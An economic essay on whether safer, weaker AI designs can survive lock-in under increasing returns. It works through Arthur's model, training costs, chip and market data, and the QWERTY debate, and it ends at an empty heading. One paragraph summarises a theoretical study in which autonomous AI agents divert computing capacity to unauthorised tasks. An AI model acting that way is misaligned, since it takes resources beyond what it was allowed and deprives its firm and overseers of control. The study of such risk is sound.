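# Can a safer but weaker kind of AI win against increasing returns to scale?

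## How increasing returns decide between competing technologies

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the 2020s are large neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers that developers tune on enormous quantities of text, images and other data. Their behaviour comes mostly from this training rather than from human design. Each success has brought their developers more money, chips, engineers and users for the next round. Some researchers would prefer designs that people can understand better, or that have less freedom to act, even if they are less capable. Whether such designs could become widely used depends partly on engineering and partly on how technologies compete when each improves as it spreads, a problem economists have studied since the 1980s.

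Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, argues in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that the current way of building AI has a "first mover advantage" in expertise and capital over any later competitor. It also argues that while the current approach keeps delivering progress, investors have less reason to fund alternatives, which are riskier and take longer to produce results. Google DeepMind has staked its business on the current approach, so it is not a neutral forecaster, but the mechanism it describes is familiar in economics. The paper does not rule out alternatives that improve capability at lower cost.

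The competing technologies here are scaled end-to-end systems, interpretable models and bounded systems. A scaled end-to-end system learns its behaviour as a whole from very large amounts of data and computation, and has few parts designed by hand. An interpretable model is built so that people can follow how it reaches an output; explaining an opaque model afterwards with a separate method does not make it interpretable. A bounded system has limits on its goals, actions or field of use built into its design. A short decision tree that a loan officer can read from top to bottom is interpretable. A neural network that can recommend a drug dose but cannot order the drug is bounded, even if nobody can follow its reasoning.

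These are matters of degree, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the range through the field's history. In symbolic AI, programmers specified intelligent behaviour in advance. Classical statistical learning left more to the data, but it used models that mathematicians could analyse, such as linear classifiers and decision trees, and offered guarantees about performance on new cases. Deep learning learns useful representations during training, and it reached unprecedented performance although theorists poorly understood why it worked. Many products mix these approaches, for instance by placing hand-written rules around a learned core.

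### "Safer" and "weaker" are separate claims

A design can be understandable without being safe, and safe without being weak. An interpretable model can make errors that people can see, and a bounded system can do harm within its bounds. Anyone who calls a design safer but weaker must show that it does less harm in use and performs worse on the tasks buyers care about.

Choosing the safer design incurs a safety tax. The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in a reference work for AI safety researchers, defines this as the extra cost of making a system aligned (roughly, making it do what people intend) compared with an unaligned alternative. It can take the form of developer time, computation or lost performance. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to the loss of all the system's performance.

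Young (2026) expressed the idea mathematically in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*. A neural network represents its input as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space of many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction v in this space and that capabilities span a set of other directions, C. The tax rate is then τ = ‖P_C v‖², the squared length of the part of v that lies within C. Safety and capability are independent when τ = 0, and every safety gain changes some capability when τ = 1. If further training can move the representation by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves capabilities unchanged is B√(1 − τ). When τ = 0.36, this is 0.8B, or four fifths of the largest gain possible if capabilities were allowed to change. The tax can also be negative, in which case a gain in capability also moves the system towards safety.

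Young also derives how the tax changes with a model's size. One part comes from a real conflict between safety and some capability, and it does not shrink with size. The other part arises because a small model has to crowd unrelated features together, and under Young's assumptions it shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. If that is right, scale makes the leading systems more capable and also lowers the tax on making them safe, which hurts a rival whose selling point is safety. But the theory covers only adjustments to an existing model. The tax on building a different kind of system from the start could be far larger.

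### Three ways to win

A safer design can win in three senses. It can survive in a niche while a stronger rival takes the rest of the market. It can be absorbed into the leading technology, as when the developer of a scaled system adopts a rival's checking method. Or it can displace the leader altogether.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026), a study of how AI development projects branched from one another, found that alternative projects succeeded when they could align with a commercial opportunity, and failed or were absorbed when others could copy their distinctive contribution. Absorption may feel like defeat to an alternative's founders, but it can be as good for the public as displacing the dominant technology, provided that the copied part still makes the whole system safer. A rule that blocks dangerous commands may still work when copied into another system, but if a design is safe because it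 has no goals of its own, copying parts of it cannot transfer that safety.

### Where increasing returns come from

In most textbook markets, a product's success eventually limits its further growth. The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *Increasing Returns*, gives the example of Norwegian hydropower. Once companies have used the good sites, further hydropower costs more, so it shares the market with oil. Under increasing returns, a technology instead becomes cheaper, better or more useful to each adopter as more people adopt it, so a firm or product that gets ahead tends to get further ahead. Alfred Marshall saw in 1890 that such a market would go to whichever firm first got a good start, but economists had no way to work out which firm that would be.

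Several mechanisms produce this feedback. The simplest is fixed costs. Developing a program costs about the same whether a thousand or a million people use it, so each further user lowers the cost per person. Another is learning by doing, in which producers find cheaper and better methods as their output accumulates. There are also network effects, roughly as Shy (2010), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, defines them, in which users gain because others have chosen the same product or a compatible one. Finally, complementary equipment and skills, such as spare parts, add-ons and trained workers, become more available for products that are widely used. All of these mechanisms operate in AI, where the most visible is the fixed cost of training a leading model.

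Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows several of them together. The economic historian Douglas Puffert recounts that the engineer George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the horse-drawn coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. Yet more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's, because a new line gains by connecting with existing ones, and because track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit what is already there. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options.

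A switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to move to another technology. A railway company that already owns track and rolling stock faces a large switching cost. Lock-in can occur even without switching costs. It is a state in which new adopters, who own nothing yet, keep choosing the leading technology even if they would have preferred a rival had the two been equally widely adopted.

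### Arthur's model

The standard account of how a market reaches that state is Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before it was published. The social scientist Scott Page writes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that it "made conditional the prevailing economic logic that markets chose the best technology".

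The model has two technologies, A and B, and two types of buyer. Type R prefers A and type S prefers B. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Each looks at what the two technologies offer at that moment, takes the better one and never chooses again. What a technology offers has a fixed part, which reflects the buyer's taste, and a part that grows with the number of earlier adopters, n_A or n_B:

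| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. The numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adoption adds.

At first each buyer chooses the technology they prefer, so A's lead, n_A − n_B, rises by one when an R arrives and falls by one when an S arrives. But type S switches to A as soon as A's lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s, because the benefit of A's larger user base then outweighs S's preference for B. From that point both types buy A, its lead can only grow, and the market is locked in. Type R likewise switches to B once B leads by more than (a_R − b_R)/r. A lead that moves at random between these two thresholds must eventually cross one of them, as the exposition *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows. Without increasing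 returns, the market does not lock in. If each adoption makes a technology less attractive to the next buyer, the market settles at an even split, as *Dynamic modeling of competing technology designs, pricing and consumer dynamics* (2007) notes in its restatement of the model.

### A worked example

Let A be a scaled end-to-end system and B a safer, bounded one. Ordinary buyers initially value A at 10 and B at 6, while safety-minded buyers value A at 4 and B at 9. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value, and a buyer who values the two equally chooses the one they initially preferred.

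Safety-minded buyers start with a preference of 5 for B, which a lead of 50 for A offsets, so they choose A once it leads by more than 50. Ordinary buyers start with a preference of 4 for A, so they choose B once it leads by more than 40. The contest therefore ends when A is 51 ahead or B is 41 ahead.

Finding the chance of each ending is the same problem as finding the chance that a gambler who bets one unit at a time reaches a target before going broke. Columbia University's *Gambler's Ruin Problem* derives the solution. If both types of buyer are equally likely to arrive, A's chance of winning rises in 92 equal steps, from 0 where B leads by 41 to 1 where A leads by 51, so it is 41/92 from a level start. If the types are not equally likely, and ordinary buyers arrive with probability p and safety-minded ones with probability q = 1 − p, A's chance from a level start is (1 − (q/p)⁴¹)/(1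 − (q/p)⁹²).

| Ordinary to safety-minded arrivals | A's lead at the start | A's chance of taking the market |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0 | 41/92, about 45% |
| 50 to 50 | 30 | 71/92, about 77% |
| 55 to 45 | 0 | about 99.97% |
| 75 to 25 | 0 | almost exactly 100% |

In the first row, B is the slightly better standard for the population as a whole, with an average taste of 7.5 against 7 for A. B still loses 45% of the time, only because of the order in which buyers happen to arrive. If A starts 30 sales ahead, perhaps because it launched earlier, A's chance of winning rises to 77%, although neither product has changed.

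The lower rows matter more for AI. Chance decides the contest only while the two groups are close to equal in size, so a design that appeals to a minority, however strongly, should not count on luck. With 55 ordinary buyers for every 45 safety-minded ones, B wins fewer than three times in ten thousand, and at three to one, its chance is about one in 36 billion billion. An evenly balanced contest lasts 2,091 purchases on average (41 × 51), while the three-to-one contest lasts about 102.

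### What a protected niche does

If a law forbids selling A to safety-minded buyers, such as hospitals or nuclear plants, they have to buy B however far ahead A is. A market like this, where law, procurement or special needs shield a technology from a stronger rival, is called a protected niche.

With three ordinary buyers to each safety-minded one, B now survives for certain and keeps about a quarter of all sales, but it becomes less useful relative to A. After 1,000 purchases, A has about 750 adopters and B about 250. A safety-minded buyer gets 9 + 25 = 34 from B, and would get 4 + 75 = 79 from A if the law allowed it. After 10,000 purchases, the buyer gets 259 from B and would get 754 from A. The protected buyers give up more every year, so they would probably lobby harder for an exemption as time passes.

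Protecting a quarter of the market only lets B survive, but protecting half can let it displace A. If the two types arrive equally often, the ban removes A's point of no return and leaves B's in place. A random walk with only one barrier is certain to hit it, so B eventually takes the ordinary buyers as well. This may take a long time. The chance that it happens within the first 10,000 purchases is about 68%, and the average wait is infinite.

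Links between the technologies reduce the advantage of being ahead. A spillover is an improvement in one technology or market that also benefits another, as when better chips for A also speed up B. A converter is a device or software layer that lets two otherwise incompatible technologies work together, which gives B's users access to part of A's network. If every sale of either product helped both equally, a lead in sales would favour neither, and each type of buyer would continue to prefer the same product.

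### Harm that the buyer does not pay for

A's victory in the three-to-one market doesn't look like a mistake, since most buyers get what they want and the average taste is 8.5 for A and 6.75 for B. The case for B has to rest on the interests of people the table doesn't include.

An externality is harm or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and seller. Suppose the ordinary buyer's values of 10 for A and 6 for B don't count harm, and that each use of A causes an expected harm of 6 to somebody, and each use of B a harm of 1. With all the harm counted, A is worth 4 at the outset and B is worth 5. But if the buyer bears only a fifth of the harm, A looks worth 8.8 and B 5.8, so the buyer chooses A. The buyer chooses B only when bearing more than four fifths of the harm.

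The timing of liability also matters. Each sale of A adds to its lead, and once the lead exceeds 10, even a buyer who pays for the whole harm prefers A. Liability introduced after that point is too late to make buyers switch, even though A gained that lead only because earlier buyers could ignore the harm.

Nobody has measured well how large the buyer's share is in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. It gives the example of a system that produces fake intimate images, where the harm falls on the people depicted. It adds that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor.

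*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes a similar gap between firms in a theoretical model where autonomous AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task. Investors in AI capacity consider their own exposure to losses but treat the probability of a loss as given, so they ignore how much their own investment increases the danger to others. An agent that values its firm's core business, for instance because revenue pays for its computing budget, has less reason to divert capacity, so the market does provide some discipline in the model.

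*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a more hopeful reason to expect some spending on safety. In its model, firms pay a provider for access to a language model and bear costs when accidents happen. The firms and the provider bargain over the fee, so the provider can gain from a safer product even if accidents don't damage its reputation. This incentive covers only harm to paying customers, so we should expect the market to undervalue safety most where the victims have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

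### What the model leaves out

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis criticized Arthur's analysis because its buyers cannot plan and its technologies have no owners. They used a second example of Arthur's, in which all buyers are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter, and its value rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth 4 at first, but its value rises by 3 for every ten. Each newcomer picks A, although B would serve a large market better. If each value holds for ten buyers, a hundred buyers would get a total of 1,450 from A or 1,750 from B.

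Liebowitz and Margolis argue that an owner of B who knew this would sell below cost at the start and recover the money later. On these figures the subsidy is small, at 6 for each of the first ten buyers and 3 for each of the next ten, or about 90 in total. They consider lock-in a market failure only if somebody knew, or could have known, of a better path and had a feasible way to reach it. They doubt that real markets often fail in this way, and dispute the famous examples of the typewriter keyboard and the video recorder.

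Puffert replies that people seldom know the later payoffs of new and unproven technologies, so the owner of B may not know them either. Foresight also does not always favour the better product, because buyers who expect A to win have one more reason to choose it at once. A safer design faces a further obstacle. The owner of B can recover an early subsidy only from people who will later pay for what B does better, and if B's main advantage is that it spares strangers harm, the owner has nobody to charge for it.

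The model also holds the merits of both products fixed, apart from the steady gain from adoption. Real technologies improve in jumps, and a jump can overturn a lead if it is large enough. In the protected-niche example, after 1,000 purchases, B would need an extra value of more than 54 to attract an ordinary buyer, which is nine times the value that buyer placed on it at the start.

The stronger the returns, the harder it is to catch up. If each adoption in the worked example added 0.01 instead of 0.1, the points of no return would be ten times further out and an even contest would take about 200,000 purchases to settle, longer than many markets exist. In computer simulations of Arthur's model, *Competing Technologies* (2010) found that halving the adoption effect from 0.01 to 0.005 was often enough to prevent lock-in among 10,000 adopters. But Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in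 & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, report that once lock-in is established, it normally withstands changes in the network effects, even by orders of magnitude. When a change was large enough to break the lock-in, the market tended to switch entirely to the other technology, though a big enough market could return to balance. They look to a third force besides the market and technology, such as political decisions, to break lock-in.

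Returns also do not rise forever. If adoption stops adding value after 300 adopters, neither technology can gain more than 30 from it. A safety-minded buyer can then never get more than 34 from A, and gets more than that from B once B has over 250 adopters. In the three-to-one market with the ban, B reaches this number at around the thousandth purchase. The government could then lift the ban, and the safety-minded buyers would stay with B. If returns never levelled off, the same niche would need permanent protection.

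## Where the leading AI systems get their advantage from scale

Increasing returns protect a leader only while they last, so the strength of each source matters. In the market for large language models, the text-trained neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, supply-side returns are large, but demand-side returns are weaker than in most digital markets. Buyers switch readily between leading models, though nearly all the models they choose from work in the same way.

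### The cost of training

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a language model into three parts. Pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns from a huge body of data, is a fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, is a smaller fixed cost for each use. Copying the finished model costs almost nothing, but running it is a variable cost, because every request uses chips and electricity.

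One estimate puts the cost of the computation for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million. Estimates of this kind usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. Spread over a million users, $130 million is $130 each, and over 100 million it is $1.30. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an estimate that training costs for leading systems grew 2.4 times a year between 2016 and 2024. At that rate, training Gemini Ultra's 2026 counterpart would cost about $1.8 billion.

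The computation used to train leading models has grown even faster than its cost, because chips have become cheaper. Korinek and Vipra report that it grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year over the 15 years to 2024, and they expect access to chips to remain a bottleneck.

As fixed costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. The market for AI is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster. They also point out that a general model can spread its cost over many uses, from correcting computer code to planning holidays. This puts a bounded system that works in only one field at a disadvantage. If it costs a tenth as much to train as a general model but has a hundredth of the users, its training cost per user is ten times higher.

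### Chips and software for one kind of arithmetic

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined that term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of its algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but training a network with many layers mostly means multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers). Ordinary processors were bad at this because they handled instructions one at a time and had to wait for data from memory. Symbolic AI, meanwhile, suited the popular programming languages LISP and Prolog.

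Deep learning began to advance rapidly after researchers started using the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip made for video games that does many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Deep learning once lost the hardware lottery but now benefits from it, since chip makers design for the matrix arithmetic that their customers need. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a computer vision design that was supposed to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips, because they rely on different operations. In 2020 a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two or three years to develop, and it made commercial sense only if demand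 would last more than three years. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, give the example of spiking neural networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change. These use much less energy than standard networks, and researchers have proposed them since the 1990s, but they have never caught on, largely because standard hardware does not suit them.

Neither example proves that the neglected design would have won on other chips, and Hooker acknowledges that this is hard to test. The handicap also depends on how far a design departs from matrix arithmetic. A short decision tree needs so little computation that it runs on any laptop. A bounded system made of neural networks can use the same GPUs as the leaders, so it benefits whenever those chips improve. The hardware lottery is most dangerous for designs that need enormous amounts of some other kind of computation.

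### Staff, and AI that helps to build AI

Skills also accumulate around the leading approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports 6.8 million enrollments in AI courses on Coursera in 2023. Korinek and Vipra explain that researchers prefer employers with enough chips for ambitious work, and that they gain from working with one another. A new firm therefore has to pay extra to hire them away. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, which leaves a smaller share at universities to teach or pursue unfashionable ideas.

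A new firm with enough money can catch up with the leaders if it uses the current approach. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-rated models. Such a firm can hire people who already know how to build language models, but one with a very different design would have to train many of its own experts.

AI that speeds up AI research may become the strongest source of increasing returns. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal model improves its next model faster than its competitors can, widening its lead unless progress becomes harder too quickly. When they wrote, Google had just announced that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. They expect that if a model could improve itself without human help, its owner's lead would grow into a monopoly.

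Outsiders also benefit from this loop if they can rent the same models. A small team with an unusual design can use a leading model to write the training code. The leaders' relative gain depends on how much better their private models are than the ones they rent out, and perhaps on whether AI is as good at developing unfamiliar designs as familiar ones.

### Google DeepMind's case against alternatives

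Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses several of these advantages to defend a planning assumption that developers will keep building the most capable systems by scaling up computation and data. Developers have already committed money to chips and data centres that a new approach could not use as efficiently, and switching might strand those assets. Google DeepMind also knows of no alternative, mature or early-stage, that comes close to competing.

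The lack of a mature rival is weaker evidence against the alternatives than it seems. If investors neglect alternatives because the current approach pays sooner, few will mature, whatever their merits. An observer in 2000 could have made the same complaint about deep learning. Google DeepMind itself says its argument is not decisive, because science has often changed direction.

The argument also covers fewer designs than it might seem to. Google DeepMind defines the current approach broadly, as using learning and search to turn large amounts of computation and data into capability. Its two examples of true alternatives are systems that hardly learn and digital emulations of human brains. A bounded system made of trained neural networks would be part of the current approach and share many of its advantages.

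Google DeepMind concedes that if the need for computation keeps growing exponentially, so will the need for capital, and investors will have more reason to back alternatives that improve capability at a lower cost. It still expects the current approach to attract the vast majority of research investment. A safer design would benefit from rising costs only if it were also cheaper. The cheap rivals that had won many customers by late 2026 were mostly open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers build them in much the same way as the leaders build theirs.

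### Has AI research become narrower?

When most researchers work on one approach, a rival approach is less likely to make a jump that could overturn a lead. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of this concentration in 1.84 million scientific papers posted to a public repository by August 2020. They picked out the papers on AI, used a statistical program to sort their contents into 750 topics, and dropped the uninformative topics.

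They then measured diversity in several ways, including evenness (how equally the topics shared the research) and distance (how different the topics were from one another). The Rao-Stirling index combines the two by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adding up the results, Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ. For two topics at a distance of 1, the index is 0.25 if each has half of the research and 0.09 if one has 90%.

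Evenness and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The distance measure mostly rose and levelled off earlier. So by 2020 AI research had stopped becoming more varied, but only some of the additional tests showed a decline.

Klinger and colleagues compared samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. It concentrated on deep learning and on uses such as advertising and product recommendations, and covered health and ethics less. The difference was less certain when they compared individual organisations and allowed for how much each had published. Companies were narrower in all twelve of their estimates for evenness and the Rao-Stirling index, but only three of the estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level. The narrowest organisations included MIT and Stanford as well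 as Google and Microsoft.

Later studies suggest that research has become more concentrated since 2022. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) covers five conferences from 2017 to 2025. At one language-processing conference, papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025. Work on machine translation levelled off after a peak around 2019, and many specialised topics lost share because they did not grow with the conference. Xia, Zhu and colleagues found in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) that language models had shifted research priorities across 77 computer science conferences.

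These measures are easy to misread. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found an apparent sharp fall in the diversity of topics in health and life sciences after 2022, but filtering out 105 stock phrases removed much of it. Counts of topics can also hide work on safety, since a paper on how to interpret a language model still counts as a paper on language models.

### What buyers do

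Korinek and Vipra list four forces that helped a few platforms take over digital markets: economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data, and users' inertia. They expect scale and inertia to matter as much in AI, but network effects are much weaker because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. User data improves the models but is not the main source of progress.

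OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, soon lost its technical lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and the leading models were close substitutes. Users comparing answers without a fixed test could be expected to prefer the top-rated model to the fourth-rated one only 57.7% of the time. OpenAI's commercial lead lasted longer. Its models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, including sales through Microsoft, and in November 2024 it was still well ahead in users and revenue. The market for chips was even more concentrated. One estimate from February 2024 put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU sales at 98%.

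Some of the best evidence on buyers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied usage there around three model releases in early 2025. Developers adopted each new model within weeks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took usage mainly from its predecessor, while Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without obviously reducing usage of rival models. Popular apps typically used a mix of models.

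Even so, users switched less than the ease of switching would suggest. Claude 3.7 remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) against Gemini's $1.25 and scored 60.4% on a coding test against Gemini's 72.9%. Limits on early access to Gemini may partly explain this. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths that the tests missed, a stronger brand, or better integration with coding tools.

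Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked OpenRouter throughout 2025. None of the ten leading models in December had been on the market in February. Those ten had about 30% of all usage in September and about 60% in December. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first among developers at some point in the year.

Open-weight models cost 87–90% less than closed models with the same test scores. Their share of usage rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, but fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a popular closed model for coding. If the products were equivalent, a price advantage that large would normally win most of the market. Either the tests don't measure some differences that buyers care about, or buyers distrust open models for reasons such as privacy, reputation and customer support.

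OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Most are app developers, many at young firms, and the company's business is to make switching easy. The data also exclude people who use ChatGPT and similar assistants directly.

### How quickly followers catch up

Open-weight models show how fast a follower can catch up within the current approach. Their lag is the time since closed models first reached the same level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it on a general index of capability. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) estimates it from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) averages it over 18 tests, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only cybersecurity.

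| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Average of 18 tests | just under 5 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was the model 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap does not seem about to disappear. Dborin's title comes from a trend on a single index, which would have reached zero on 3 December 2026 if it had continued. Dborin did not trust that trend, because the average over all 18 tests had stayed flat. Raschka measured the 93-day lag on that same date, though on a different index.

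The leaders also catch up with one another. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held the top score for about a year, but the lead later changed hands more often and usually by smaller margins. According to Mozilla, the four best models on a widely used index in September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60% as much.

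Followers move this fast partly because they can use the same kinds of chips, skills and methods as the leaders, and can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the best open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth, and they report fears that language models will become a commodity. Becoming a commodity would reduce individual developers' profits, but it would not make the current approach easier to displace, because a new approach would face many cheap competitors instead of a few expensive ones.

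### Memory, agents and connected accounts

For people who use an assistant directly, memory and agents can make switching harder. An assistant with a record of the user's earlier conversations has an advantage over a new one without it. An agent, which carries out tasks over many steps, may also need access to the user's email and payment accounts. Anyone who switches has to connect those accounts again and explain their preferences again. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that flat subscription fees also discourage people from signing up with a second provider.

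It is unclear how much these things raised switching costs in 2026, because the OpenRouter studies end in 2025 and leave out consumer assistants. Evidence from 2026 suggests that software developers can still switch easily. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs models for other companies, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's own service for developers handled at the end of March.

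### Would easy switching help a different design?

Replacing one language model with another is easy because both take in text and produce text. OpenRouter makes it easier by converting between different companies' interfaces. Users could even take an assistant's memory with them if the company let them export it as text, since any other language model could read it.

A system with a different design might not be able to directly replace a language model. An interpretable model may need a table of figures instead of a written request, and a bounded system may return a probability when the buyer wants a finished piece of work. The buyer would then have to reorganise the work around the new system. Studies of the market for language models cannot measure this switching cost, because every product in them is a language model.

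Free switching would not be enough to make a weaker, bounded system competitive. Suppose the leading model is worth $100 a month to a firm and costs $20, for a net gain of $80. A close follower worth $97 and costing $12 would leave the firm with $85, so it would move if switching cost less than $5. A bounded system worth $70 at the same $12 price would leave only $58. The firm would not choose it even if both switching and the system itself were free. Buyers in Arthur's model also had no switching costs, and the market still locked in.

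Easy switching can also hurt a new design, because the customers it attracts can leave just as easily. Models that dominated OpenRouter in early 2025 had negligible shares by December. The developer of a new design would need to keep its customers longer than that to recover a large fixed cost.

A weaker design has its best chance in work that does not need the most capable model. In December 2025, about 90% of usage on OpenRouter went to models that scored 0.6 or less on an index where the best scored more than 0.7. The models people used for translation averaged 0.32, compared with 0.51 for programming. But buyers accept these models mainly because they are cheap. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. A safer design with fixed capabilities would have to keep cutting its price at a similar rate, or find buyers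 who will pay more for safety.

A bounded system with a compatible interface could handle the requests it is good at and leave the rest to a scaled system, since software developers can already send different requests to different models. In Microsoft's records, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms still relied on a single model for over 90% of their usage.

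## Whether the worse design really won in keyboards and video recorders

Much of the pessimism about alternative technologies rests on two stories in which the worse design won, but the evidence that it did is weak in both cases. In one, people type on the QWERTY keyboard, although August Dvorak patented a much faster layout in the 1930s. In the other, the VHS video recorder drove out Sony's Betamax, although Betamax was the better machine. A profile of Arthur by IIASA, the Austrian research institute where he once worked, includes both stories. If they are true, a safer AI design could lose even if its buyers would have been happier with it.

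### How QWERTY became the standard

The economic historian Paul David made the keyboard famous among economists with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its typebars, the metal arms that strike the paper, would jam less often. David doesn't say that Sholes wanted to slow typists down, a popular claim that the IIASA profile repeats. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some of these had a more sensible layout, with the most useful letters in the middle row. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

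David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Its teachers adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, so each new QWERTY machine or typist made the layout more attractive to other offices and typists. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers with other layouts switched to QWERTY. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

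This explains how a worse layout could win, but David also needed evidence that QWERTY was worse. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard supposedly paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

### The Navy trial and Strong's test

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. They describe the Navy trial in *Typing Errors* (1996), their summary for *Reason* magazine.

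Fourteen Navy typists practised on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They began at 32 words a minute and reached 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%, from 29 words a minute. *The Dvorak Keyboard* adds that, according to Dvorak, his typists needed an average of 52 hours to regain their old speed.

The claim about payback roughly follows from these figures. A typist who gives up 83 hours of work at 32 words a minute, and then gains 24 words a minute, makes up the loss in about 111 hours, or 14 eight-hour days. But this calculation attributes the whole gain to the new keyboard, and the QWERTY group had shown that slow typists also improve with practice on QWERTY.

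The Navy also measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last. For the QWERTY typists, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three of those typists had scored zero at the start. Averaging raised the QWERTY group's measured starting speed and lowered its measured final speed. Reason reports that the change to the starting speed alone cut the measured gain by almost half, which suggests a true gain of around 50%.

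That would still leave Dvorak ahead, but the trial had other faults. The report does not state how the Navy chose the typists, or whether the QWERTY group's machines were newly overhauled like the Dvorak group's. The Dvorak typists were unusually dexterous for people who typed so slowly, so they had plenty of room to improve. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was serving as the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and reportedly ran the trial himself.

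That last point comes from Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, who tested the Dvorak keyboard in 1956 for the General Services Administration, a US government agency. Strong retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

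Strong's test had a better comparison group than the Navy's, but it was small. It also addressed only whether an office should retrain its existing typists, not which layout a beginner should learn.

### How much worse is QWERTY?

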